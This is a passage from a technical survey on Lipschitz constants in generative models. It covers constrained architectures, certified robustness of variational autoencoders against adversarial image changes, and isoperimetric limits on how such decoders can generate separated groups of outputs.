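| GroupSort, groups of four | 1.64 | 2.31 |

Changing the activation and changing the constraint both helped. These networks take images as input instead of generating them, so the numbers do not measure how much either change would improve a decoder's images.

Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed and bounded set. Their construction limits row sums instead of spectral norms, and they left open whether the result holds for spectral norms.

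ReLUs can do better inside a specially designed residual block. Kuang and colleagues describe convex potential layers, which compute

$$h - \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

This block is 1-Lipschitz for every $W$ and $b$, because a ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1. When $W$ is the column $(1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the block swaps the two entries if $h_1 > h_2$, by subtracting $h_1 - h_2$ from the first and adding it to the second, and otherwise changes nothing. It therefore sorts the pair, as MaxMin does, but the usual rule for residual blocks gives it a bound of $1 + 2 = 3$. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that a class of 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function.

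### Penalising the product

Instead of constraining each layer, training can minimise

$$\text{loss} + \mu \prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W_k\|_2,$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. Kuang and colleagues choose a target for the product and adjust $\mu$ every 200 steps, multiplying it by the ratio of the current product to the target. If the product is 20% too high, $\mu$ rises by 20%. The penalty alone guarantees nothing, but the product of the finished network's norms is still a proven bound.

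A penalty can also make the bound tighter. Large networks have spare weights, so many settings compute almost the same function, and the penalty favours those with a small product. For example, rescaling the hidden units in the running example lowers the product from 6 to 3 without changing any output. Training can also realign neighbouring layers, which rescaling single units cannot do. In the earlier case of square matrices that multiply to the identity, minimising the product reduces it to 1, the true constant. With ReLUs between the layers, the smallest product can still exceed the true constant, as it does for $|x|$.

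*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) provides the best evidence that training can close the gap. Its classifiers have an extra class that means "not certified". The score of this class is the highest, relative to the winner, that the Lipschitz bound allows any rival class to reach under a perturbation of a chosen size. Training treats the extra class as always wrong, so it lowers the product of spectral norms wherever a large product prevents certification.

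The largest Lipschitz ratio that Leino and colleagues found by searching after training was 83% of the upper bound on MNIST, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The bounds were therefore at most about 1.2, 1.4 and 2.1 times the true constants. On ordinary classifiers the bounds were several orders of magnitude larger.

The loss of accuracy depended on the task. On MNIST, with perturbations of length up to 0.3, accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 99.2% to 99.0%. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of length up to 0.14, it fell from 85.7% to 77.0%. All these classifiers used pairwise sorting instead of ReLUs, so a penalty might not tighten the bound of a ReLU decoder equally well.

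### An autoencoder experiment

Kuang and colleagues tested several of these methods on autoencoders, which pass an image through an encoder and a decoder and try to reproduce it. They used MNIST digits and a bottleneck of $d$ numbers between the two halves. Each autoencoder computes

$$x \mapsto U f(U^{-1}x),$$

where $f$ is a network with a Lipschitz bound of at most 1 and $U$ is an invertible triangular matrix that training also adjusts. The autoencoder therefore never increases distances in the norm $\|U^{-1}x\|_2$. The limit of 1 is a natural choice, because an autoencoder that reproduces its data perfectly leaves distances within the data unchanged.

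The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which projects each image onto the $d$-dimensional flat surface that best fits the training data. PCA has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the smallest squared error of any affine autoencoder, so a nonlinear network is worth using only if it does better.

Their own network replaces each ReLU with a pair of outputs, $\cos t$ and $\sin t$. The squares of their slopes, $-\sin t$ and $\cos t$, sum to 1, so a small perturbation keeps its length at every input. The pair also makes biases unnecessary, because a shifted sine is a weighted sum of $\sin t$ and $\cos t$. When two shifted sines cancel, their combined weights are zero, and the product of spectral norms reflects this.

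The table gives the mean squared error per pixel on the training images, in thousandths, for four of the five bottleneck sizes tested. Sandwich, AOL, CPL (the convex potential layers above) and SLL are ReLU designs whose bound is 1 by construction.

| Method | $d=8$ | $d=16$ | $d=64$ | $d=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 37.87 | 27.29 | 9.29 | 4.29 |
| Sine and cosine, penalised product | 33.37 | 22.66 | 7.03 | 3.38 |
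| ReLU, penalised product | 37.87 | 28.29 | 10.61 | 6.02 |
| CPL | 37.87 | 27.30 | 9.29 | 4.27 |
| SLL | 37.87 | 27.30 | 9.29 | 4.27 |
| AOL | 38.85 | 28.61 | 10.11 | 5.11 |
| Sandwich | 42.01 | 30.49 | 12.02 | 7.77 |
| MaxMin | 37.87 | 27.29 | 9.28 | 4.27 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 37.87 | 27.30 | 9.39 | 6.59 |

No ReLU method beat PCA by more than 0.5%, and several did worse. The sine-cosine network's error was 12% to 24% lower than PCA's. Errors on the test images followed the same pattern.

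The ReLU results fit the theory that a constrained ReLU network must be nearly linear to preserve distances. But sorting activations preserve length, and the networks that used them did no better than PCA, so the theory is at most part of the explanation. The same digits were much easier to classify under a constraint, with test accuracy between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method tested and every bound from 10 to 100.

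The experiment used one simple dataset and one random seed. It had no unconstrained autoencoder for comparison, so the results do not show how much error the constraint adds. The bound covers the encoder and decoder together, in a norm that differs between networks. Converting it to Euclidean distance multiplies it by the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of $U$, and Kuang and colleagues did not limit this ratio.

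The experiment also did not establish that the penalty made the bounds tight. A search over pairs of inputs found ratios of output distance to input distance between 0.52 and 0.76 for the sine-cosine networks and between 0.25 and 0.51 for the penalised ReLU networks, while the bounds were all between 0.97 and 1. The search may have missed the steepest directions. It found at most 0.46 for the CPL networks, even though their errors nearly match PCA's and a network that closely imitates PCA must have a Lipschitz constant near 1.

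### Smoothing from noise

An ordinary VAE has no explicit Lipschitz constraint, but its training discourages steep decoders. The decoder has to reconstruct the image from a noisy latent vector, and the steeper it is, the more the noise distorts the reconstruction.

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, turn this into a formula. Let $\mu$ be the encoder's mean, $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of the noise in latent entry $i$, and $J_i$ the column of the decoder's Jacobian for that entry. If the noise is small, the expected reconstruction loss is about

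$$\tfrac12\|x - g(\mu)\|^2 + \tfrac12\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,\|J_i\|^2.$$

The second term penalises steepness. The encoder could avoid it by removing the noise, but VAE training also penalises noise levels far from the prior's, with a weight called $\beta$. The best compromise is

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{1 + \|J_i\|^2/\beta},$$

so the encoder adds less noise to the entries to which the decoder is more sensitive. Substituting this value leaves a penalty on the decoder of

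$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i \ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{\|J_i\|^2}{\beta}\Big).$$

This penalty grows slowly with column length. With $\beta = 1$, it is 1.15 for a column of length 3 and 3.40 for a column of length 30, so a tenfold increase in steepness adds only 2.25 to the loss. The increase still lowers the total loss if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than 2.25. The penalty is also averaged over training images, so it gives little information about latent vectors far from their encodings.

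On MNIST, the approximate loss stayed close to the real one over a wide range of $\beta$, with larger gaps at larger values. Raising $\beta$ made generated faces blurrier. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) generalises the formula and finds that $\beta$ and the variance the VAE assumes for each pixel affect the lengths of the Jacobian's columns in the same way.

Camuto and Willetts (2022), in *Variational Autoencoders*, reach a similar conclusion by another route: more encoder noise favours smoother decoders with smaller Lipschitz constants. In one demonstration, a VAE with a single latent entry learned a wavy curve. As they raised the noise's standard deviation from 0.1 to 1, the reconstructed curve lost its finer waves. Part of their argument is an inequality for a function $f$ with one output and Lipschitz constant $L$:

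$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(z)\big) \le L^2\,\sigma_{\max}^2,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest standard deviation of the noise in $z$. For a given level of noise, a large variance in the output proves that $L$ is large, but a small variance does not prove that $L$ is small. Suppose $f$ is flat except for one ramp that rises by 0.01 with a slope of 1,000. Its output varies by at most 0.01 under any noise, so its variance is at most 0.000025, yet its Lipschitz constant is 1,000.

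StyleGAN2, a 2020 GAN for photorealistic images, uses a path length penalty to smooth its generator. The penalty measures how strongly the image responds to small changes in an intermediate latent vector, and discourages departures from the running average of that response. This makes the generator's sensitivity more uniform, but not necessarily small. Training evaluates the penalty only at sampled latent vectors, so it provides no Lipschitz bound.

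## Does a decoder bound protect against changes to the encoder's input?

A decoder bound alone does not protect against an attacker who alters the image before it is encoded, because the encoder can turn a small change in the image into a large change in the latent vector. If the encoder's Lipschitz constant is 100, an image change of length 0.1 can move the latent vector by 10. A decoder bound of 5 then allows an output change of 50, which is more than the largest possible distance between two 784-pixel images with pixel values in [0, 1], 28.

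Let $\mu(x)$ be the mean that the encoder computes for the image $x$, and let $\eta$ be a change to the image. Suppose $\mu$ has Lipschitz constant at most $b$ and the decoder $g$ has constant at most $a$. If the decoder receives $\mu(x)$ without added noise, the two constants multiply:

$$\|g(\mu(x+\eta)) - g(\mu(x))\| \le ab\,\|\eta\|.$$

Lowering the decoder's constant $a$ does not help if the encoder's constant $b$ rises to match, as happens when the latent space is stretched. Good reconstruction also prevents both constants from being small. If an autoencoder reproduces two different images $x$ and $x'$ exactly, then $\|x - x'\| \le a\,\|\mu(x) - \mu(x')\|$, so $b$ must be at least $1/a$. For example, if $a$ is 0.01, $b$ must be at least 100.

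### Attacks through the encoder

The latent-space attack makes the encoder give one image the latent code of another. The attacker picks a target image $x_t$ and looks for a small $\eta$ that solves

$$\min_{\|\eta\| \le s}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x+\eta)\,\big\|\,q(z \mid x_t)\big),$$

where $q(z \mid x)$ is the encoder's Gaussian distribution over latent vectors, $s$ is the largest allowed change, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ. The decoder does not appear in this objective. It only has to do its normal job, which is to turn the target's code into the target's image.

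Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) used this attack in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* on MNIST digits and SVHN photographs of house numbers. They penalised the length of $\eta$ instead of capping it, and tried 100 penalty strengths on each of 25 image pairs. Autoencoders were much harder to fool than classifiers. Distortions small enough to mislead a classifier barely changed the reconstructions, and moving a reconstruction closer to the target required a proportional increase in distortion. For some pairs, though, hand-tuning the penalty produced an image that still resembled the original but decoded to something close to the target.

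Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, had more success, mainly with a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with a GAN's discriminator. In their scenario, a sender compresses a picture from a web page and a receiver decodes it. The attacker controls only the web page but can choose the image the receiver sees. On MNIST, the latent-space attack changed images by an average distance of 2.96, or about 0.105 per pixel, and almost every attacked digit decoded to a zero, as intended. Random noise of the same size made no significant difference.

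Kos and colleagues also tried matching the decoded output to the target directly. Tabacof and colleagues had only managed to blur the reconstruction this way. On MNIST it worked as well as the latent-space attack, but it took about three times as long because every step has to run the decoder. On the house numbers it produced about 5 passable zeros in 100 attempts, compared with about 85 for the latent-space attack. On photographs of faces it was slightly better.

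The maximum-damage attack has no target. It looks for the change that moves the reconstruction furthest:

$$\max_{\|\eta\| \le s}\ \|g(z_\eta) - g(z)\|,$$

where $z_\eta$ and $z$ are latent vectors drawn for the altered and the original image. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, introduced a version that measures the damage from the noise-free reconstruction $g(\mu(x))$. They let the attack act on the encoder's mean, on its standard deviation, or on both, and found that most of the damage came through the mean.

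Both attacks follow gradients, and gradients can fail. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, trace some failures to layers with singular values near zero. Such layers shrink the gradient on its way back to the image, so the attack stalls and the autoencoder looks safer than it is. Their attack, GRILL, maximises

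$$(\text{change in the output}) \times (\text{sum of the changes in the intermediate layers}).$$

By the product rule, the gradient of this objective includes the gradients of the intermediate changes, multiplied by the output change. Some of these products remain nonzero when the gradient of the output change has vanished.

They tested GRILL on five autoencoders, using a single perturbation for all images and a limit on the change to any pixel value. On NVAE, a VAE with several levels of latent variables and many layers of this kind, GRILL increased the output distortion by 38% to 57% over earlier attacks. On DiffAE, which decodes with a diffusion model, the increase over the best earlier attack was 14% to 16%. Two models with better-conditioned layers showed little or no increase.

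The differences were larger when the autoencoders had a defence. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) proposed using random sampling to move the latent vector towards more likely values before decoding. Attacks that accounted for this kind of defence did up to 102% more damage on NVAE, and up to 78% more on a β-VAE, when they used GRILL instead of the best earlier objective.

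### What a guarantee for a VAE can promise

A classifier's certificate can promise that the predicted class stays the same. A VAE's reconstruction changes with almost any change to the image, and it also varies between runs on the same image, because the encoder adds noise. Camuto and colleagues therefore proposed a probabilistic criterion, which Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, use in a more general form. A VAE is $(r, \varepsilon)$-robust to the change $\eta$ at the image $x$ if

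$$\Pr\big[\|g(z_\eta) - g(z)\| \le r\big] > \varepsilon,$$

where $z_\eta$ and $z$ are independent draws. With $r = 8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the two reconstructions must be within a distance of 8 more often than not. The robustness margin at $x$ is the largest radius such that this holds for every shorter $\eta$.

Camuto and colleagues derived an approximate lower limit on the margin for $\varepsilon = 0.5$, measuring distances from the noise-free reconstruction:

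$$\frac{\min_i \sigma_i(x)\;\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J_\mu(x)\|_F}.$$

Here $\sigma_i(x)$ is the noise in latent entry $i$, $J_\mu$ is the Jacobian of the encoder's mean, and $p$ is the probability that noise alone leaves the reconstruction within $r$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $p = 0.99$ gives 2.33. A smaller Jacobian widens the margin. More noise also widens it, until the noise degrades the reconstruction enough to lower $p$.

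The decoder's Lipschitz constant does not appear in this formula, because the noise smooths out the decoder's behaviour, however steep the decoder is. But the formula treats the encoder as linear near $x$, and $p$ has to be estimated for each image after training. Barrett and colleagues used Lipschitz constants because they wanted a guarantee that they could set before training and that would hold for all images.

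### The theorem of Barrett and colleagues

The theorem needs three Lipschitz constants: $a$ for the decoder, $b$ for the encoder's mean $\mu$, and $c$ for the encoder's standard deviation $\sigma$, which also depends on the image. The noise is Gaussian and independent across latent entries.

Since the decoder magnifies distances by at most $a$, the reconstructions can be more than $r$ apart only if the latent vectors are more than $r/a$ apart. Markov's inequality limits how often that happens. It holds that a non-negative random quantity reaches a value $t$ with probability at most its mean divided by $t$. Applied to the squared latent distance, it gives

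$$\Pr\Big[\|z_\eta - z\| \ge \frac{r}{a}\Big] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|z_\eta - z\|^2}{(r/a)^2}.$$

The difference between two independent Gaussian vectors is Gaussian. Its mean is the difference of their means and its variances are the sums of theirs, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_\eta - z\|^2 = \|\mu(x+\eta) - \mu(x)\|^2 + \|\sigma(x+\eta)\|^2 + \|\sigma(x)\|^2.$$

The first term is at most $b^2\|\eta\|^2$. The other two add up to at most $\|\sigma(x+\eta) + \sigma(x)\|^2$, because standard deviations are never negative, and that is at most $(c\|\eta\| + 2\|\sigma(x)\|)^2$. Putting the pieces together,

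$$\Pr\big[\|g(z_\eta) - g(z)\| \le r\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{a^2\big(b^2\|\eta\|^2 + (c\|\eta\| + 2\|\sigma(x)\|)^2\big)}{r^2}.$$

The full theorem also has a second bound, which replaces Markov's inequality with a limit on the tail of the chi-squared distribution (the distribution of a sum of squared standard Gaussians). With $d \ge 2$ latent entries and

$$u = \frac{(r/a - b\|\eta\|)^2}{(c\|\eta\| + 2\|\sigma(x)\|)^2},$$

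the probability of a change larger than $r$ is at most

$$\frac{e^{d/2}}{\sqrt{\pi}\,d^{(d-1)/2}} \cdot \frac{u^{d/2}e^{-u/2}}{u - d + 2},$$

provided that $b\|\eta\| \le r/a$ and $u > d - 2$. Whichever of the two bounds is smaller applies.

If the noise $\sigma$ is the same for every image, then $c = 0$ and the margin no longer depends on the image. Requiring the Markov bound to leave a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ and solving for $\|\eta\|$ gives the certified radius

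$$R = \frac{\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)(r/a)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|^2}}{b}.$$

For $a = b = 5$, $r = 8$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\|\sigma\| = 0.1$, $r/a$ is 1.6. Half its square is 1.28, and subtracting 0.04 leaves 1.24, so the radius is $\sqrt{1.24}/5 \approx 0.22$. The table compares this guarantee with two others for the same $r$. One uses the chi-squared bound for a probability of 99% with ten latent entries, and the other is the radius $r/(ab)$ for an encoder that adds no noise.

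| $a = b$ | Radius for a probability of 50% | Radius for a probability of 99% | Radius without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.05 | none | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.01 | none | 0.02 |
| 30 | none | none | 0.009 |

Markov's inequality gives no guarantee at 99% in any of these cases, so both bounds are useful. At 50%, the number under the square root is negative for any encoder once $a$ exceeds about 28. The decoder could then turn the encoder's noise into output changes larger than $r$ too often for a 50% guarantee, even if the image is unchanged.

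If the noise varies with the image, the radius is the positive solution $R$ of

$$(b^2 + c^2)R^2 + 4c\,\|\sigma(x)\|\,R + 4\|\sigma(x)\|^2 = (1-\varepsilon)(r/a)^2.$$

With $c = 5$ as well, the radius falls from 0.22 to 0.14. Barrett and colleagues' Lemma 2 gives a formula for this solution with $4\|\sigma(x)\|$ where their proof has $4\|\sigma(x)\|^2$. When $\|\sigma(x)\|$ is below 1, the missing square makes the radius too small (0.11 here), which is still safe. When $\|\sigma(x)\|$ is above 1, it makes the radius too large, so the formula is unsafe. The formula for fixed noise includes the square.

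### What a loose product bound costs here

If the decoder's true constant is 5 but its product of spectral norms is 30, the theorem certifies a radius of 0.22 with the true constants and no radius with the product, for the same VAE. A product of 1,000 would be usable only if $\|\sigma\|$ were below about 0.003.

A loose bound on the encoder also reduces the certified radius, because $b$ is in the denominator. Without noise, the radius is $r/(ab)$, so if both products are ten times too large, the certified radius is 100 times too small. The product bounds of ordinary trained networks are therefore usually of little use in this theorem. A useful radius requires either tighter bounds or training that constrains the networks.

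Camuto and colleagues' formula is another option when the decoder's bound is too loose to be useful. If the noise is fixed, replacing the Jacobian norm with $b$ removes the need to treat the encoder as linear. Suppose a noise vector of length 0.1 is spread evenly over ten latent entries, so that each has a standard deviation of 0.032, and let $b = 5$ and $p = 0.99$. The radius is then about 0.015, without using a decoder bound. However, $p$ must be estimated by sampling at each image, so the guarantee is statistical and applies to one image at a time.

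### Experiments

Barrett and colleagues trained VAEs with ten latent dimensions on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes. They used a separate three-layer fully connected network, with 512 units per hidden layer, for each of the encoder's mean, the encoder's standard deviation and the decoder. To keep each network's Lipschitz constant at or below a chosen $M$, they used orthonormal weight matrices and GroupSort activations and multiplied each layer's output by $M^{1/3}$.

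To measure a margin, they started from a large radius and ran maximum-damage attacks from several random starting points. If any attack broke the $(r, \varepsilon)$ criterion, they reduced the radius and repeated the attacks. The measured margins exceeded the certified ones in every case, as they must if the theorem and the attacks are both sound. The measured margins also grew as the Lipschitz constants shrank, and for every constant tested they were larger on average than those of an ordinary VAE.

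These measurements have two weaknesses. If an attack stalls, the measured margin is too large, a problem GRILL addresses. The ordinary VAEs also used ReLUs while the constrained ones used GroupSort, so the comparison changed the activation as well as the constraint.

With a standard Gaussian prior, the useful Lipschitz constants were between about 5 and 10. Below 5 the reconstructions were too poor, and above 10 the VAEs were about as robust as ordinary ones. Within that range, smaller constants consistently gave larger margins and poorer reconstructions.

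The certified radii are small compared with the input changes used in attacks. Kos and colleagues' successful attacks on other networks changed the input by 2.96 on average, compared with a certified radius of 0.22. That radius is an average change of about 0.008 per pixel, or two of 256 grey levels. The allowed output change is also large: a distance of 8 exceeds the 6.4 that typically separates a digit from the nearest one with a different label, so the certificate does not rule out a changed digit. With $r = 4$, the radius for $a = b = 5$ falls to 0.11.

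Barrett and colleagues accept that their bounds may often be loose, but argue that Lipschitz methods are loose in other settings too and that some looseness may be unavoidable in a guarantee fixed before training. They consider the method suited to cases where robustness must be guaranteed, even at a lower level than tests would suggest. This is a fair defence of certificates in general, but it is less convincing at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where the guarantee allows failure in almost half of all draws.

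Some of the bound's looseness is easy to remove. The decoders end in a sigmoid, which Barrett and colleagues count as 1-Lipschitz, although its Lipschitz constant is 1/4. Using 1/4 lowers the bound for a decoder built for a constant of 5 to 1.25 and raises the certified radius for $r = 8$ from 0.22 to 0.90, without retraining.

### Codes that spread out

The constrained VAEs' codes also spread far beyond the prior, whereas an ordinary VAE's codes cluster around it. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a decoder with a limited slope needs more distance between codes to produce distinguishable images. The inequality $\|x - x'\| \le a\,\|\mu(x) - \mu(x')\|$ supports this. For exact reconstruction, two images 10 apart need codes at least 2 apart when $a = 5$ and at least 10 apart when $a = 1$.

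Spreading out the codes causes problems when the decoder generates new images. A latent vector drawn from the prior may land where few codes fell during training. The codes may also stop overlapping, which turns the latent space into something like a look-up table, where points between codes have no clear meaning. Raising $\beta$, the weight on the VAE's penalty for departures from the prior, reduced the spread.

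The same weight also affects robustness directly. Camuto and colleagues found that raising it increased the encoder's noise and reduced its Jacobian norm, and that both changes widened the measured margins on MNIST, but too high a weight destroyed the reconstructions. Camuto and Willetts describe a more selective method, which smooths the encoder's mean by adding Gaussian noise to the training images, but neither method sets a Lipschitz bound.

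### Later methods

*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) introduces CIVET, a training method that drops the Lipschitz constraints and the fixed noise. CIVET computes an upper bound on the VAE's worst error over a whole region of inputs and trains the network to reduce that bound. To its developers' knowledge, it is the first certified training method for VAEs without either restriction. The individual networks don't need small global Lipschitz constants, so the certificate doesn't use the product of spectral norms.

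Work on larger models has relied on adversarial training, which gives no certificate. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) applies it to the VAE in Stable Diffusion. Its parameter $\alpha$ balances robustness against the quality of unperturbed images, and smaller values improved reconstructions of attacked images. Plots of the latent change along two random directions around an image looked smoother after this training, but they can easily miss the direction in which the latent changes most.

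## What does a small constant imply for the distribution a decoder generates?

A decoder with a small Lipschitz constant cannot cleanly separate different kinds of output. If it generates two separate groups of images equally often, some minimum share of its samples must fall between the groups. If a classifier sorts the decoder's images into two equally common classes, many images lie close to one in the other class. Both results follow from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality.

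### Gaussian isoperimetry

Draw latent vectors from a standard Gaussian and pick any region that contains a share $p$ of them. How many lie in the region or within a distance $r$ of it? Borell (1975) and Sudakov and Tsirelson (1978) proved that the share is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r\big),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $t$. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Half-spaces, which consist of everything on one side of a flat boundary, reach the minimum exactly. Among regions of a given probability, they therefore have the least probability close to their boundary.

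If a region has probability 1/2, the inequality implies that enlarging it by $r = 1$ raises its probability to at least $\Phi(1) \approx 84\%$. This minimum is the same for any number of latent entries, but some regions grow more. With 100 latent entries, a ball around the origin that holds half the probability has a radius of about 10, and enlarging it by 1 raises its probability to about 92%.

A decoder with constant $L$ magnifies distances by at most a factor of $L$, so two outputs that are $D$ apart must come from latent vectors at least $D/L$ apart. The two results use only this property of the decoder.

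### Samples between the groups

Suppose a decoder generates two groups of outputs, $D$ apart, each with probability $p$. The latent regions that produce them are at least $D/L$ apart. If we enlarge the first region by $D/L$, it still doesn't overlap the second, so its probability is at most $1-p$:

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + D/L\big) \le 1 - p = \Phi\big(-\Phi^{-1}(p)\big).$$

This gives $p \le \Phi(-D/2L)$, so the share of samples in neither group is

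$$1 - 2p \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{D}{2L}\Big) - 1.$$

More groups make matters worse. With $m$ equally likely groups, enlarge each latent region by $D/2L$. The enlarged regions don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and the share of samples outside all groups is at least $1 - m\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1/m) - D/2L\big)$. For groups 10 apart, the minimum shares are:

| Lipschitz constant | 2 groups | 10 groups | 100 groups |
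|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 63% | 76% |
| 50 | 8% | 16% | 24% |
| 400 | 1% | 2% | 3% |

For two groups, a small ReLU decoder reaches the limit:

$$g(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(10z + 5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(10z - 5) - 5.$$

The decoder outputs −5 when $z$ is below −0.5 and 5 when $z$ is above 0.5, with a ramp of slope 10 in between. A standard Gaussian $z$ falls on the ramp 38% of the time.

A decoder can reduce the share of samples that fall between the two groups by generating fewer samples from one group. At $L = 10$, if the second group gets only 1% of the samples, the share in between can fall to about 8%. A decoder with a small constant therefore has to generate blends, drop groups, or do some of both.

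In some applications, a blend of two valid outputs is useless. A robot arm, for example, can often reach the same point in two quite different postures, but the average of the two may not reach it. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, study networks that turn Gaussian noise into robot actions. They show that a map with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give substantial probability to many well-separated actions. They also find little of this ambiguity about which action to take in standard robot simulation benchmarks, so the limit may rarely matter there.

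### GANs and VAEs with two modes

The most direct study of this limit is by Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* Their main theorem carries the isoperimetric inequality over to the outputs. For any set $A$ of outputs, let $A_r$ be the set of all points within $r$ of it. Then

$$\Pr[g(z) \in A_r] \;\ge\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\Pr[g(z) \in A]\big) + \frac{r}{L}\Big).$$

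They apply it to an even mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$ and centres $D$ apart. A decoder that reproduces this mixture exactly needs

$$L \ge \sigma\,e^{D^2/(8\sigma^2)}.$$

For $\sigma = 1$ and $D = 10$ this is about 270,000. The number is so large because the mixture has almost no probability halfway between its centres, and an exact copy must have equally little there. An approximate copy can have a much smaller constant. By the table above, a constant of 400 is compatible with only 1% of samples in the gap.

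Salmona and colleagues also bound the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the data form two equally likely groups, the distance between the data and the decoder's samples is at least $\Phi(D/2L) - \tfrac12$, or 19% when $D = L$. They say their bounds are not tight. In this case, applying the isoperimetric inequality directly gives $\Phi(D/L) - \tfrac12$, or 34% when $D = L$.

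They trained a VAE and a GAN, each with one latent number, on 50,000 samples from two Gaussians of standard deviation 1, centred at $-m$ and $m$. At $m = 10$, the VAE generated both modes but also many samples between them. The GAN reached a much larger Lipschitz constant and generated few samples in between, but it missed parts of the distribution. For both networks, the probability between $-m/2$ and $m/2$ was close to the minimum their Lipschitz constants allowed. As $m$ grew, the constants were soon far below the value needed to reproduce the two-Gaussian distribution exactly.

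Spectral normalisation of the generator, which holds its Lipschitz constant near 1, made the GAN concentrate on a single mode, as expected from the formula. With modes at −10 and 10 and $L = 1$, a generator that treated both equally would put more than 99.9999% of its samples between −5 and 5. A gradient penalty with targets of 5, 15 and 25 allowed that share to fall as low as 68%, 26% and 16%, respectively. As the target rose, the GAN began to generate both modes, but its training became less stable and more prone to mode collapse.

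Salmona and colleagues repeated the comparison with images, using 10,000 noisy copies each of one handwritten 3 and one handwritten 7. Neither the VAE nor the GAN learned to generate such copies. Both did better on all the 3s and 7s in MNIST, possibly because real digits form less separated groups. It is an open question whether natural images form separated groups. Salmona and colleagues suggest that the success of GANs on photographs of faces may be a sign that those images do not.

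### Why diffusion models do better

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps, using the same network each time. On the two-Gaussian data, Salmona and colleagues' diffusion model generated both modes and put fewer samples between them than the GAN did, even though its network had a smaller Lipschitz constant. It also separated the noisy 3s and 7s but generated them in the wrong proportions.

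The likely explanation is that the whole sampler has a different constant from the network. *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (2025) shows that a diffusion model's final output is a Lipschitz function of all the Gaussian noise it uses, with a constant no larger than the product of its steps' constants. This product can be large even if each factor is only slightly above 1.

*Cumulative Marginal Matching for One-Step Diffusion* (2026) works this out for a related sampler, which moves a point in $n$ equal steps with a velocity that a network computes. If the network has constant $L$, each step has constant at most $1 + L/n$, so the whole sampler has constant at most

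$$\Big(1 + \frac{L}{n}\Big)^n \le e^L.$$

For $L = 5$, the ceiling is 6 with one step, 58 with ten and never more than 148 with any number of steps. Using fewer steps makes generation faster but lowers the ceiling, so a one-step generator needs a steeper network to separate the same groups.

Diffusion models therefore escape the limit only in the sense that their network can stay gentle. The sampler as a whole still has to be steep somewhere. Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models*, prove this even for maps that have no finite Lipschitz constant, and their result covers diffusion samplers. For two equal groups $D$ apart with a share $s$ of the samples in the gap, it implies that

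$$s \times (\text{average Jacobian norm over the latent vectors that land in the gap}) \;\ge\; D\,\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tfrac{1-s}{2})\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. With $D = 10$ and $s = 1\%$, the average is at least 399.

The decoder can be steep only in a thin strip of latent space and flat everywhere else. Its output is then very sensitive to small changes in latent vectors near the strip. In a version of the ramp decoder with slope 400, a latent perturbation of length 0.1 can move about 6% of all samples from one group to the other.

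Diffusion models also generate some blends. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained one on 50,000 samples from three narrow Gaussians centred at 1, 2 and 3, and drew 100 million samples from it. Some fell between neighbouring modes, where there was no training data. At each step, the ideal correction jumps between modes, but the network learns a smooth approximation. The number of blends fell with more training data, with more sampling steps, and when they moved one mode further away. For a fixed Lipschitz constant, the minimum number of samples in a gap rises as the gap widens, so the sampler presumably became steeper. Aithal and colleagues offer the same mechanism as an explanation for generated hands with extra fingers.

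### How generators divide the latent space

If some samples must fall between groups, a good generator should divide its latent space so that as few latent vectors as possible lie near a border. For two equal groups, the best border is flat and passes through the origin. Milman and Neeman (2022) showed that for $m$ equal groups, the best division assigns each latent vector to the nearest of $m$ equidistant points, provided $m$ is at most one more than the number of latent entries. With three groups, the borders look like a three-bladed propeller.

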